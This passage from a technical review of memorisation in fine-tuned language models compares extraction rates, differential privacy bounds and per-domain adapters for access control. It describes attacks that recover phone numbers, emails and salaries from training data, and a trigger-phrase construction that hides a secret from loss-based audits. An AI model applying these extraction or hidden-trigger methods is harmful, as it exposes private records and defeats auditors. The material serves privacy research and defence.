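| Llama-3.2-1B, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
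| Gemma-2-2B, clipped | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
| VaultGemma-1B, clipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |

With ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B's extraction rate rises from 16.4 per cent at five repetitions to 94.7 per cent at 20, while Gemma-3-1B has barely started to leak at 20. Each column uses different canaries, so some groups might have been easier to recover than others. Noor and colleagues checked this on Gemma-2-2B by varying how often the same 50 canaries were repeated. Extraction rose from zero at one appearance to 36 per cent at five and 98 per cent at 50, so repetition itself caused the increase.

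The number of repetitions that makes canaries extractable depends on the training settings, so a company should not take a safe number from the table. When the settings were chosen separately for each model to get the best task performance, ten repetitions were enough to recover 93.6 per cent of canaries from Gemma-3-1B and 95.8 per cent from VaultGemma-1B, compared with 1.1 per cent and zero in the table. VaultGemma's private pretraining did not protect the canaries, because its guarantee covers the data used at that stage and not what a company adds later.

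Company files also repeat details more often than people notice. A director's phone number may be in the signature of every email the director sent, and a supplier's bank details may be on every invoice.

### What clipping and noise changed

DP-SGD is a training method that clips each example's gradient, as in the clipped runs, and then adds random noise. Running clipping alone let Noor and colleagues see how much of the protection comes from clipping and how much from the noise.

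Clipping alone did not reliably reduce leakage. It raised the number of repetitions at which at least half the canaries leaked from 10 to 50 for Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 10 to 20 for Gemma-2-2B. At 50 repetitions it made almost no difference to leakage from VaultGemma-1B, and Gemma-3-1B leaked more with clipping than without. The clipped Gemma-3-1B also did better on the ordinary tasks (78.3 per cent on MNLI, against 74.6 without clipping), so it may have learned all its training data more thoroughly, including the canaries.

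When training added noise at an epsilon of 5, the attack recovered no canaries in 9,600 trials (800 canaries on four models, with three seeds each). Ordinary training allowed 2,231 extractions in the same number of trials. Asking for each canary ten times, with some randomness in the answers, also recovered nothing, as did further runs at epsilons of 3 and 8.

Accuracy fell sharply, though by different amounts.

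| Model | MNLI, ordinary training | MNLI, DP-SGD | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% | 89.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 90.1% | 83.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% | 88.7% | 47.8% |

MNLI has three possible answers, so VaultGemma-1B ended up doing no better than guessing. This makes the zero result harder to interpret, because a model that has learned very little has very little to leak. The separately chosen settings largely resolve this problem, at least for Gemma-2-2B. With them, it scored 79.2 per cent on MNLI under DP-SGD, against 87.2 per cent without it, and was still good at listing personal details. The attack recovered no canaries at 1, 10 or 50 repetitions, so the eight-point loss in accuracy may be acceptable.

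Even so, the zero comes from particular attacks on small models, and Noor and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that extraction is impossible. The formal guarantee doesn't explain the result by itself, because it weakens with repetition. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, however, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that differential privacy sometimes reduced leakage more than the alternatives they tried, but was unstable, very sensitive to training settings and liable to damage performance.

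### Why membership scores miss the records that leak

Noor and colleagues tested whether the records with the strongest membership signal are also the ones that extraction attacks recover. An auditor might hope so, because membership tests take less compute than extraction attacks. The study used three scores: the model's loss on each canary, the rank of that loss among the losses on unused canaries, and the score from a recent window-based attack, which looks for signs of memorisation in short stretches of a text instead of averaging over the whole text.

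They took only canaries that had been in the training data and tested how well each score separated those the extraction attack recovered from the rest. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen recovered canary scores higher than a randomly chosen unrecovered one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Across the ordinary and clipped runs, with 3,613 extractions in 19,200 trials, the AUROC was 0.691 for loss, 0.689 for the ranking and 0.544 for the window-based attack. For individual models, the window-based figure ranged from 0.468 to 0.791.

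One likely reason is that evidence of membership depends on how much training raised a record's probability, whereas extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. Suppose training raises the probability of each correct digit in a ten-digit phone number from 0.1 to 0.4. The full number is now about a million times as probable as before, which is overwhelming evidence of membership. But if a wrong digit has a probability of 0.45 at even one position, a model that always picks the most likely digit will get the number wrong. Sampling from the probabilities would produce the correct number about once in 10,000 attempts. By contrast, an email address made of five fragments, each of which rises from 0.4 to 0.9, becomes only 58 times as probable, but a model that always picks the most likely fragment will produce it on the first attempt.

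An audit that relied on membership scores alone could therefore go wrong in both directions. The ordinary runs of Gemma-3-1B leaked 61.7 per cent of the most repeated canaries, even though the window-based attack could hardly distinguish trained canaries from unused ones (0.514). VaultGemma-1B had a worse score on the same test (0.697) but leaked no canary that had appeared fewer than 20 times. The firm couldn't use a poor score to identify which HR files to remove, or a good score to show that their contents were safe. A good score would be evidence about labels meant to hide whether a file was used in training, but only against the attack the auditor used.

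An average result can hide leaks of individual records. Maricato studied Pythia, a family of open models whose original training data is public, and found that adding membership tests based on the models' sampled answers did not significantly improve a classifier that read only the candidate documents. Yet the largest version tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced the exact email address or phone number from 83 of 500 training documents. This count excludes documents whose identifier the model also produced after unrelated text. The rate rose with model size, from 5.6 per cent of documents at 410 million parameters to 16.6 per cent at 6.9 billion. Removing near-duplicate documents before training made no detectable difference. Because a label protects every record that carries it, these individual leaks matter more than the average result.

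### The same model, with much higher leakage

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, extracted far more from one of the models that Noor and colleagues later used. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B on staff emails from the American energy company Enron, released by a federal regulator during an investigation. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a phone number into 14,500 background emails. Half of the 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times.

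Given the text before the number, Llama-3.2-1B completed the number correctly for 33.5 per cent of the emails that had appeared once and 73.6 per cent of those that had appeared five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the figures were 44.8 and 94.4 per cent. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing from Llama-3.2-1B after one appearance and 16.4 per cent after five.

Both teams trained adapters of the same rank for three passes. But Al Sahili and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, 20 times as high, and their training set had roughly 19,000 examples, counting repeats, compared with 83,450. The Enron emails have also been public for years, so the models may already have been trained on some of the numbers. The differences in learning rate and training set size are consistent with *TRAP* (2026), a study of student essays, job applications and clinical reports, which found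 that models memorised more sensitive details with higher learning rates, smaller training sets and training that continued after performance on held-out data had stopped improving. When training stopped at that point, model size had no consistent effect. Szep and colleagues, however, suggest that small, specialised training sets may reduce memorisation, though without removing the risk.

Results from a somewhat larger fine-tuned model fall between those of the two studies. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on reports about cyberattacks for 14 passes and recovered between 12 and 22 per cent of the sensitive items, depending on their type. Some of these were easy to guess, such as port 80, which is the standard port for web traffic and appears in many reports. Email addresses are harder to guess, and about 13 per cent of those leaked.

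Fine-tuning is a particularly exposed stage of training. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that membership attacks do little better than chance on most pretraining data, because a model typically sees it only once and among a huge variety of text. The attacks work much better on fine-tuning data, because there is less of it and the model sees it several times.

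Al Sahili and colleagues also found that once a model had produced a phone number, its confidence in that number was a good guide to whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.906 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.913 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. This is compatible with Noor and colleagues' result, which applies to an auditor who has the true number and wants to know whether the model will produce it, whereas this one applies to an attacker who has a number the model produced and wants to know whether it is true. At least in these experiments, membership scores are more useful to the attacker. If Ben could see the model's confidence as well as its words, he could tell a leaked salary from an invented one.

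### Leaks in different words

All these counts depend on exact strings, so they are sensitive to how someone phrases the question. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports that rewording an English prompt cut the number of recovered email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original, and rewording it in another language cut it to about a tenth. An attacker who knows the exact preceding text is therefore close to the worst case for this kind of secret, and Ben would get far fewer phone numbers by asking in his own words.

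That is less reassuring about the paraphrased leaks that Bhatt and colleagues worry about. If a model trained on the HR files about the Leeds closure told Ben "the firm is leaving Yorkshire this spring", that answer would score zero in every extraction test described so far. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Sander and colleagues showing that the amount of text a model repeats word for word doesn't necessarily predict what people can learn by asking it ordinary questions.

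*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) gives an idea of how much leakage exact matching misses, although it examined documents that agents had looked up, not fine-tuned weights. Of 200 outputs, 88 contained a private item word for word. A check for meaning found 12 more that revealed something useful to an attacker, so exact matching missed 12 of the 100 outputs that leaked.

### Older data that later training exposes

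A model can also pass an extraction test and then fail it after further training on unrelated data. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary text, with no attacker involved, could cause a model to reveal personal details from its pretraining that it hadn't revealed before. This happened even though models tend to forget older material as they learn. They recommend that audits cover a model's whole training history, not only the latest stage.

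The older data doesn't have to be present in the new training set. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that had learned people's email addresses from the Enron corpus and then partly lost the ability to recall them during further training on Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning one of these models, GPT-2 Medium, on its own unverified guesses raised the number of addresses recovered from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models, none larger than four billion parameters, the gains ranged from 6 to 21 addresses.

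A control experiment by Li and colleagues supports the idea that the information was already in the weights. They applied the same trained adapters to a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after, so the adapters had not supplied any addresses. The 13 were presumably work addresses that are easy to guess from a name. But the effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random values, and it almost disappeared when they had first trained the model specifically to suppress the addresses.

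Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, found a similar effect in much larger models. They rewarded models for answering general-knowledge questions correctly, using training data with no email addresses in it. Before and after training, they tested the models on 200 Enron addresses, excluding any that followed a standard pattern from the person's name. The share of addresses produced within ten attempts rose from 15.5 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, and from 0.5 to 5 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's invented addresses stayed at zero, so it was recalling addresses and not just guessing more freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often as before, and a company that checked only general ability and refusals before releasing it would have missed the increased leakage.

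The most dramatic claims concern books, and they are somewhat overstated. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced text from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, in single passages of up to about 460 words. The paper reports that the models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when researchers normally require about 37, and that the detailed summaries in the prompts may supply many of the matching words. A breakdown by Liu and colleagues supports much of the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, 76.6 per cent of the matched text was in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6 per cent in runs of 50 or more. But Cooper accepts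 that the long passages are real extraction, and that fine-tuning can reveal what a model learned earlier.

These results support Denning's rule that new weights inherit the label of the old ones, whatever the new data is. If the firm took a model trained on HR files, found that it leaked nothing, and fine-tuned it again on the 100 public documents, the result would still carry {HR}, and the earlier test would no longer apply to it. Permission to fine-tune a model is also stronger than permission to question it. If Ben could train his own adapter on top of the HR model, he might recover information that he could not get by questioning the original.

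## What differential privacy can promise about a label

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the outcome of training, whatever anyone does with the model afterwards. A developer can prove this limit in advance because it is a property of the training procedure. By contrast, a model that passes an extraction test may fail it after its next round of training.

### The definition and noninterference

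Let A be a training procedure that makes random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ by one record. Such a pair are called neighbours. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The presence of a record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 148 times as likely at ε = 5. The parameter δ allows a small probability of outcomes that break this limit. A procedure that published a whole record with probability δ would still meet the guarantee, so developers set δ far below one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure.

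*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out two rules that matter for labels. The first, post-processing, is that no later computation can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The HR files stay just as protected if Ben asks a million questions or inspects the weights, or if the firm fine-tunes the model again on public documents. The second, composition, is that the ε and δ values of separate releases add up. If the firm trains a new model on the same HR files every month at ε = 1, a year of releases has an ε of 12.

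The relaxed noninterference that Tiwari and colleagues offer has the same form. If o and o′ are the answers from two models whose training sets agree on everything a reader may see, then for every set O of possible answers it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(o ∈ O) / P(o′ ∈ O) ≤ e^ε

At ε = 0 the two probabilities must be equal, which is ordinary noninterference. When ε is above zero, this condition is much stronger than the usual differential privacy condition, because it lets whole domains differ, not just one record.

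A training procedure with ε = 0 and δ = 0 for single records gives the same guarantee for any number of records. Adding and removing records one at a time can turn any training set into any other, so the procedure must produce the same distribution of models from every training set. It therefore satisfies noninterference but learns nothing. Useful training needs an ε above zero, and the guarantee then depends heavily on the number of related records.

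### How DP-SGD limits each record

Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, set out the usual training method, DP-SGD, step by step. Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of B records.
2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record.
3. Clip each gradient by dividing it by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where C is a chosen limit. If C is 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
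4. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Change the weights by a small step against the result.

After clipping, no record can move the sum by more than C, so noise on that scale can hide whether the record was included. Before training, software uses the number of records, the batch size and the number of updates to calculate the σ needed for the chosen ε and δ.

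For a given σ, the noise added to the sum of the gradients is the same size however many records are in the batch, so averaging over a larger batch leaves less noise. For an adapter with 65,536 parameters, with C and σ both set to 1, the noise has a length of about 256, the square root of 65,536. Averaged over 10,000 records, that falls to about 0.026, while the average gradient can be as long as 1. Averaged over three records, the noise has a length of about 85, far longer than the average gradient can be.

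### Record, user or domain

The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as one record. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 240,000 Enron emails. The median sender had written two of these emails, but one sender had written 5,049. A guarantee for each email protects that sender far less than the median sender.

User-level privacy treats everything one person wrote as a single unit. One way to achieve it is to keep at most k emails from each sender and rely on group privacy, under which a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. The other is to change DP-SGD so that it draws senders instead of emails, averages the gradients from each sender's emails, and clips that average. The second method usually gave slightly better models, but perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between) still rose from about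 19 without noise to 28.3 at ε = 8 and 33.4 at ε = 1.

A company could go further and treat a whole security domain, such as HR, as the protected unit instead of one sender. But the example firm has only three domains, so the noise would have to hide one contribution among three, as in the calculation where the noise reached a length of 85. Asha and Ben use the same weights, so noise that hid the HR files from Ben would also hide them from Asha.

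### How guessable the secret is

An ε of 5 sounds small, but what it permits depends on the secret. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out the exact relationship. Their attacker knows the text before a secret, may put any number of questions to the model, and finally submits a list of m guesses. Let κ be the best chance of success that the attacker could have without the record's help, using everything else available, including the rest of the training set. Under pure differential privacy, the chance of success with the model is at most the smaller of

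e^ε κ  and  1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ)

Both limits follow from the definition. Including the record can multiply the probability of a correct guess by at most e^ε, which gives the limit e^ε κ. It can also reduce the probability of a wrong guess by at most a factor of e^ε. That probability was at least 1 − κ without the record, so it is at least e^(−ε)(1 − κ) with it, and the probability of a correct guess is at most 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ).

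With ε = 5 and one guess, e^ε is about 148.4 and e^(−ε) is about 0.0067. If every possible value of the secret is equally likely, the limits are:

| Secret | Chance without the record (κ) | e^ε κ | 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − κ) | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1.5 in 100 million | 99.3% | 1.5 in 100 million |
| Four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 1.5% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
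| One of ten salary bands | 10% | over 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

A differentially private program can reach the last figure. For example, a program might print one of ten salary bands. If a colleague's file is missing, it prints each band with probability 10 per cent. If the file is present, it prints the right band with probability 99.4 per cent and each wrong band with probability 0.067 per cent. Adding the file makes the right band about ten times as likely and each wrong band about 148 times less likely, and both changes are within the limit for ε = 5. The program is therefore differentially private, even though it reveals the colleague's salary band almost every time. Che and colleagues prove that programs of this kind reach their bound exactly.

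They also state the condition in terms of min-entropy, which measures how hard a secret is to guess. It is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value, so a fair coin toss has one bit. To keep extraction at or below a chosen rate τ of no more than one half, it is enough that

min-entropy ≥ ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

For one guess, ε = 5 and a tolerated rate of 1 per cent, the secret needs about 13.9 bits. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits, which is well above that threshold. A random PIN has 13.3 bits and falls just below it, which agrees with the 1.5 per cent in the table. A salary band has only 3.3 bits, which is far too few.

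Even a long number can be easy to guess. If Ben knows that all the firm's phone numbers start with the same eight digits, only 100 possibilities remain, and the limit for a ten-digit number rises from 1.5 in 100 million to 99.3 per cent. Much of what HR would want to protect also has few possible values, such as whether a post is on the list of cuts or which of four offices will close.

In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) conclude more broadly that differential privacy is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent extraction, because it limits only how much a text's probability rises, and extraction depends on the final probability. Che and colleagues reconcile the two results by showing that, in their extraction game, if a private model leaks a secret above a chosen rate, that secret was already fairly easy to guess.

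For a confidentiality label, how much a file raises the chance of someone learning its contents matters more than the final chance. If a model trained without HR's files would complete a standard legal notice correctly, a correct completion reveals nothing about HR's copy. The same output could still be a problem for a copyright owner, whose interests Liu, Evans and Xiong also consider. The salary band is different, because the file raises Ben's chance of learning it from 10 to 99.4 per cent.

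### Memorisation without extraction, and the reverse

Auditors often measure counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with a document against models trained with another document in its place. They score each model between 0 and 1 on the document, for example by the average probability it gives each correct next word, and take the difference between the two groups' average scores. Che and colleagues prove that pure differential privacy caps this difference at tanh(ε/2) if the guarantee covers replacing one record with another. The cap is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.99 at ε = 5, where it excludes almost nothing because the difference cannot exceed 1.

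Che and colleagues use two constructions to show that extraction can succeed despite a low memorisation score and fail despite a high one.

In one of them, a model memorises a secret but nobody can extract it. Suppose that, at each position in a ten-digit number, the model gives half the probability to the right digit and half to a decoy. The average probability of a correct digit has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, which is strong evidence of memorisation. But this leaves 1,024 equally likely numbers, so one guess succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers built a similar structure with 256 possible answers into the training data of Pythia-410m, a membership test based on loss identified the secrets perfectly, but lists of 16 guesses contained the secret in only one of 16 trials.

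The other construction hides a secret behind a trigger. The model behaves exactly like the base model on the document that contains the secret, but prints the secret whenever someone enters the trigger, a phrase that doesn't occur in that document. Any score computed along the document's own text is therefore the same as the base model's, even though one prompt recovers the whole secret. The researchers produced a close approximation in Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B by fine-tuning them on ordinary data mixed with documents that paired a trigger with a secret. The trigger recovered the secret at least 98 per cent of the time, and the text that normally preceded the secret never did.

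These constructions explain why loss-based audits can err in both directions. The audits measure how well a model predicts a document from that document's own words, so they can flag a secret that nobody can recover and miss one that a single prompt can extract. Tests of whether a model has forgotten a document have the same weakness.

In real models, the blind spot was only partial. For secrets of one or two tokens (words or word fragments), the best of the common membership tests detected 8 to 23 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. At 16 tokens it detected at least 94 per cent, because the model had learned how the later parts of the secret followed from the earlier ones. LiRA, an attack that needs more computation because it trains additional models for comparison, detected the secrets at every length. To defeat it, the researchers had to leave the base model untouched and place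 a lookup table in front of it that responded only to the trigger. The threat comes from someone who controls the training or the service, such as an outside company paid to fine-tune the firm's model. An employee who can only add documents to a shared folder has less power than the attacker in the proof.

Differential privacy with a small ε would rule out the trigger if the guarantee covered every route by which the secret reached the model. At ε = 5, a secret with 33 bits of min-entropy can't go from nearly unguessable to certain. But this protection comes from how the developer trained the model, so an auditor who sees only the finished model can't confirm it with a clean loss test.

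An auditor who plants canaries to check a claim of differential privacy must also make them hard enough to guess. Che and colleagues trained Pythia-410m at ε = 4, for which their threshold of difficulty was 9.09 bits. Guessing without the trained model reproduced 32.1 per cent of the canaries below that threshold, so recovering one of those would prove nothing. It reproduced none of the 39 canaries above the threshold.

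### Why the guarantee runs out for related documents

Suppose the firm trains at ε = 1 for each record, and the same ten-digit number appears in all 20 HR documents. Group privacy gives an ε of 20 for the whole set. The upper limit on the chance of extracting the number rises from about 3 in 10 billion to about 5 per cent, and for a four-digit PIN the limit is practically 100 per cent.

The smallest of Tiwari and colleagues' Reddit domains has about 3,000 samples, so training at ε = 1 per sample gives a factor of e^3000 for the domain, a number with more than 1,300 digits. To reach an ε of 5 for the domain by this rule, the developer would have to train at an ε below 0.002 per sample. More careful calculations can improve on simple multiplication, but not by enough to matter here. Che and colleagues found the exact cap on memorisation for k copies of a record. At ε = 1, the cap is 0.63 for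 two copies, where the simple rule gives 0.76, and 0.98 for eight copies.

The δ grows as well. For k records it becomes

δ_k = δ (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

and once it reaches 1 the guarantee permits anything. This affects even VaultGemma-1B. In *VaultGemma* (2025), the Google team that built it reports pretraining at ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software could split a long document across several sequences and sample the same document up to seven times, and every repeated sequence counted as a separate unit. By the formula above, δ is about 0.46 for 12 related sequences and more than 1 for 13. A document that filled two sequences and was sampled seven times would therefore have no guarantee as a whole.

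Yet when the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every earlier Gemma model tested had reproduced some. Noor and colleagues likewise recovered no canaries from models trained with DP-SGD, even those repeated 50 times. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m with ε from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. They extracted nothing, and no memorisation score exceeded 0.006. Without noise, the score for eight copies was 0.55.

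These results are consistent with the mathematics. The bound has to hold for every procedure that satisfies the definition, including the program that prints salaries, whereas DP-SGD was not designed to reveal anything. A bound of 100 per cent is also compatible with an observed rate of zero. The bound was low enough for the experiment to reveal a violation in only eight of the 28 private settings that Che and colleagues tried. In the rest, the training protected the canaries better than the guarantee required. This is useful evidence, but only about the attacks and secrets they tested.

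A stricter measure also finds less improvement. Liu, Evans and Xiong estimate the number of queries an ideal attacker would need. They rank the possible next tokens by probability at each position in a text, and assume the attacker can adjust the model's settings so that it chooses with equal probability among the correct token and those ranked above it. If the correct digit ranks second at all ten positions in a number, a test that always takes the most likely digit fails every time, but this attacker succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. A real attacker would not know the correct token's rank at each position, so the estimate is deliberately pessimistic. By this measure, DP-SGD reduced extraction from a GPT-2 model trained on Enron emails, but lowering ε further brought only limited gains, especially for passages of ten tokens.

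The same arithmetic applies to integrity. If the supplier's brochure is one record and the firm trains at ε = 5, its presence can raise the chance of a particular wrong account number by a factor of at most e^5, from one in a million to about one in 6,700. But if the supplier gets three brochures into the training set, the factor is e^15, more than three million, and the guarantee no longer sets a useful limit.

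### Whom the method suits

Critics object that differential privacy permits some leakage and withholds information from people entitled to it. Bhatt and colleagues add that developers often have to choose a large ε to keep a model useful. Tiwari and colleagues stress that the noise affects every reader, while access control can let each person benefit from the domains they may read. They cite studies of GPT-2 in which fine-tuning at ε = 8 reduced accuracy by 1 to 40 per cent, even though it protected only single examples.

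Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) show in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that differential privacy can deprive authorised readers of accurate information. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to be in its original training data. They then asked it to write those articles and checked its claims against the originals. The share of correct claims was 32.9 per cent before fine-tuning and 37.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. With differential privacy it was 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, so the more private model showed no measurable gain from fine-tuning. It filled the gaps in its knowledge with false statements.

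In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times in each pass. DP-SGD made the extraction attacks fail, but it also suppresses useful facts, because it can't distinguish a phone number that Ben must not learn from a budget code that Asha needs.

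The pretraining results show a similar loss. VaultGemma answered 11.2 per cent of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, while Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, answered 39.8 per cent. The Google team judges VaultGemma about as useful overall as non-private models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy makes more sense when there are many domains and nobody needs the details in anyone else's. Tiwari and colleagues accept that if each of millions of users is a separate domain, user-level differential privacy may be more practical than their own approach, which would need an adapter for every user. For example, users of a messaging service that suggests the next word benefit from common phrases but have no reason to learn one another's addresses. With so many users, training can also use large batches to dilute the noise, as VaultGemma did with batches of about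 518,000 sequences.

In that setting, differential privacy can also preserve a greeting that thousands of people use, while its noise should hide a complaint that one person made. Noninterference can't distinguish between the two. Differential privacy doesn't depend on correct access lists either, so a mislabelled file gets the same protection as any other record.

In the example firm, however, this distinction often fails to separate confidential facts from harmless ones. HR's standard greeting and the planned closure of the Leeds office may appear in the same eight documents. If the unit of protection is a single document, the guarantee lets the model learn both as shared patterns. Making all of HR the unit limits what the model can learn about either, for Asha as well as Ben.

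## Separate parameters for each security domain

The firm can keep restricted material out of the shared weights instead of adding noise, which would hide the HR files from Asha as well as Ben. It starts with a public base model and never changes it. It trains one adapter on the Finance documents and another on the HR documents, and gives each adapter the label of its training documents. When a question arrives, software outside the model looks up who is asking and loads only the adapters that person may use. Ben's answers come from the base model and the Finance adapter. Rewriting all 20 HR documents would change neither, so his answers would stay the same.

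This protection relies on the software that chooses the adapters, which acts as the reference monitor. Like the rule that Bhatt and colleagues propose, it is independent of what the model has memorised.

Asha is harder to serve because she may read both departments' files. Training a separate model for every access policy could require 2^m models for m domains, since each policy either includes or omits each domain. For fifty departments, that is more than a thousand trillion models, whereas training one adapter per department requires only fifty adapters. But no single adapter has learned from both the list of cuts and the budget, and answering Asha's question about the cost of the reorganisation requires both, so the system must combine the two adapters when she asks.

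### Choosing experts without consulting forbidden ones

Tiwari and colleagues call the parameters trained on one domain an expert. They train each expert on its domain's documents and no other restricted material. They tried several kinds of expert on GPT-2 and found that fine-tuning a full copy of the model beat a small adapter by at most 0.1 per cent, so they used adapters.

Running every permitted expert would be slow, and irrelevant experts make the answers worse, so a component called a gate picks the few that suit the text. Most models built from experts learn their gate from all the training data. Such a gate would let the HR files influence which experts run for Ben, even if the HR expert never ran. Tiwari and colleagues therefore designed three gates that need no such training.

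The first method is for users who can name the relevant domain, such as an employee writing a report for a known project. The software has a precomputed table of how well each expert predicts sample text from each domain. It checks that the user may read the named domain, and stops if not. It then takes that domain's row, removes the experts the user may not use, and ranks the rest.

If nobody names the domain, the pairwise gate compares the opening of the user's text with each domain the user may read. It represents each as a vector of 768 numbers, measures how similar the opening's vector is to each domain's, and adds a bonus for domains with more training data. The bonus depends on a domain's share of the documents this user can read, because a share of all documents would change whenever HR added files, even if the user could not read them.

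Both of these gates satisfy noninterference, but the clustered gate, meant for very large numbers of domains, does not. It saves time by sorting the domains into clusters beforehand and comparing the user's text only with domains in the nearest cluster. Tiwari and colleagues recompute each cluster's centre from the domains the user may read, and state that this keeps the other domains from influencing the choice of cluster. But the software forms the clusters from all domains, including those the user may not read.

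Suppose Ben is allowed to use the experts for budgets, invoices and contracts. Their vectors lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10, and HR's vector lies at 11. If the software forms two clusters, it groups budgets with invoices, and contracts with HR. Counting only Ben's domains, the clusters' centres are at 2 and 10. Ben's text lies at 6.5, which is nearer to 10, so he gets the contracts expert. HR then rewrites its files, and its vector moves to 30. Now HR has a cluster to itself, and Ben's three domains share the other. The closest expert to his text is now invoices, at a distance of 2.5, ahead of contracts at 3.5. HR's rewrite has changed which expert ranks first for Ben, even though his own text and documents are the same.

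Ben would find it hard to learn much from this because he sees only its effect on the wording of his answers. It still violates Tiwari and colleagues' own definition, and using the pairwise gate instead would fix that while adding little time. In their tests, the pairwise gate predicted text slightly better and took 0.16 seconds to search 10,000 domains, compared with about ten seconds to write 500 tokens.

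### Combining the experts

After the gate has chosen, the system can combine the experts' outputs or their parameters. To combine outputs, it runs each expert separately and averages their predictions for the next token. The weight of expert j depends on how well it predicted the text so far:

weight of j = P(text so far | j) / Σ P(text so far | i), summed over the chosen experts i

If the Finance expert gave Asha's text four times the probability that the HR expert did, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The calculation includes only experts she may use. The other method averages the experts' parameters, weighted by the gate's scores, and runs the merged expert once. With either method, the answer carries the join of the experts' labels, and so does the merged expert if the firm saves it.

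Tiwari and colleagues tested the design on GPT-2 with 50 Reddit communities as domains, and on Meta's OPT with 79 code repositories as domains. They measured how much the design reduced perplexity compared with a model trained only on public data.

| Test | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Reddit, one domain open to the user | 11.5% |
| Reddit, all 50 domains open, outputs combined | 38% |
| Reddit, all 50 domains open, parameters combined | 29% |
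| Reddit, ordinary fine-tuning on everything, no access control | 48% |
| Code, all of a language's repositories open | 44–62%, depending on the language |
| Code, ordinary fine-tuning on everything, no access control | about 75% |

Separating the parameters therefore preserved most of the benefit of the restricted data. Much of that benefit remained even when the user could not access the community or repository that the test text came from, as long as they could access enough others. In that case, two to four experts worked best.

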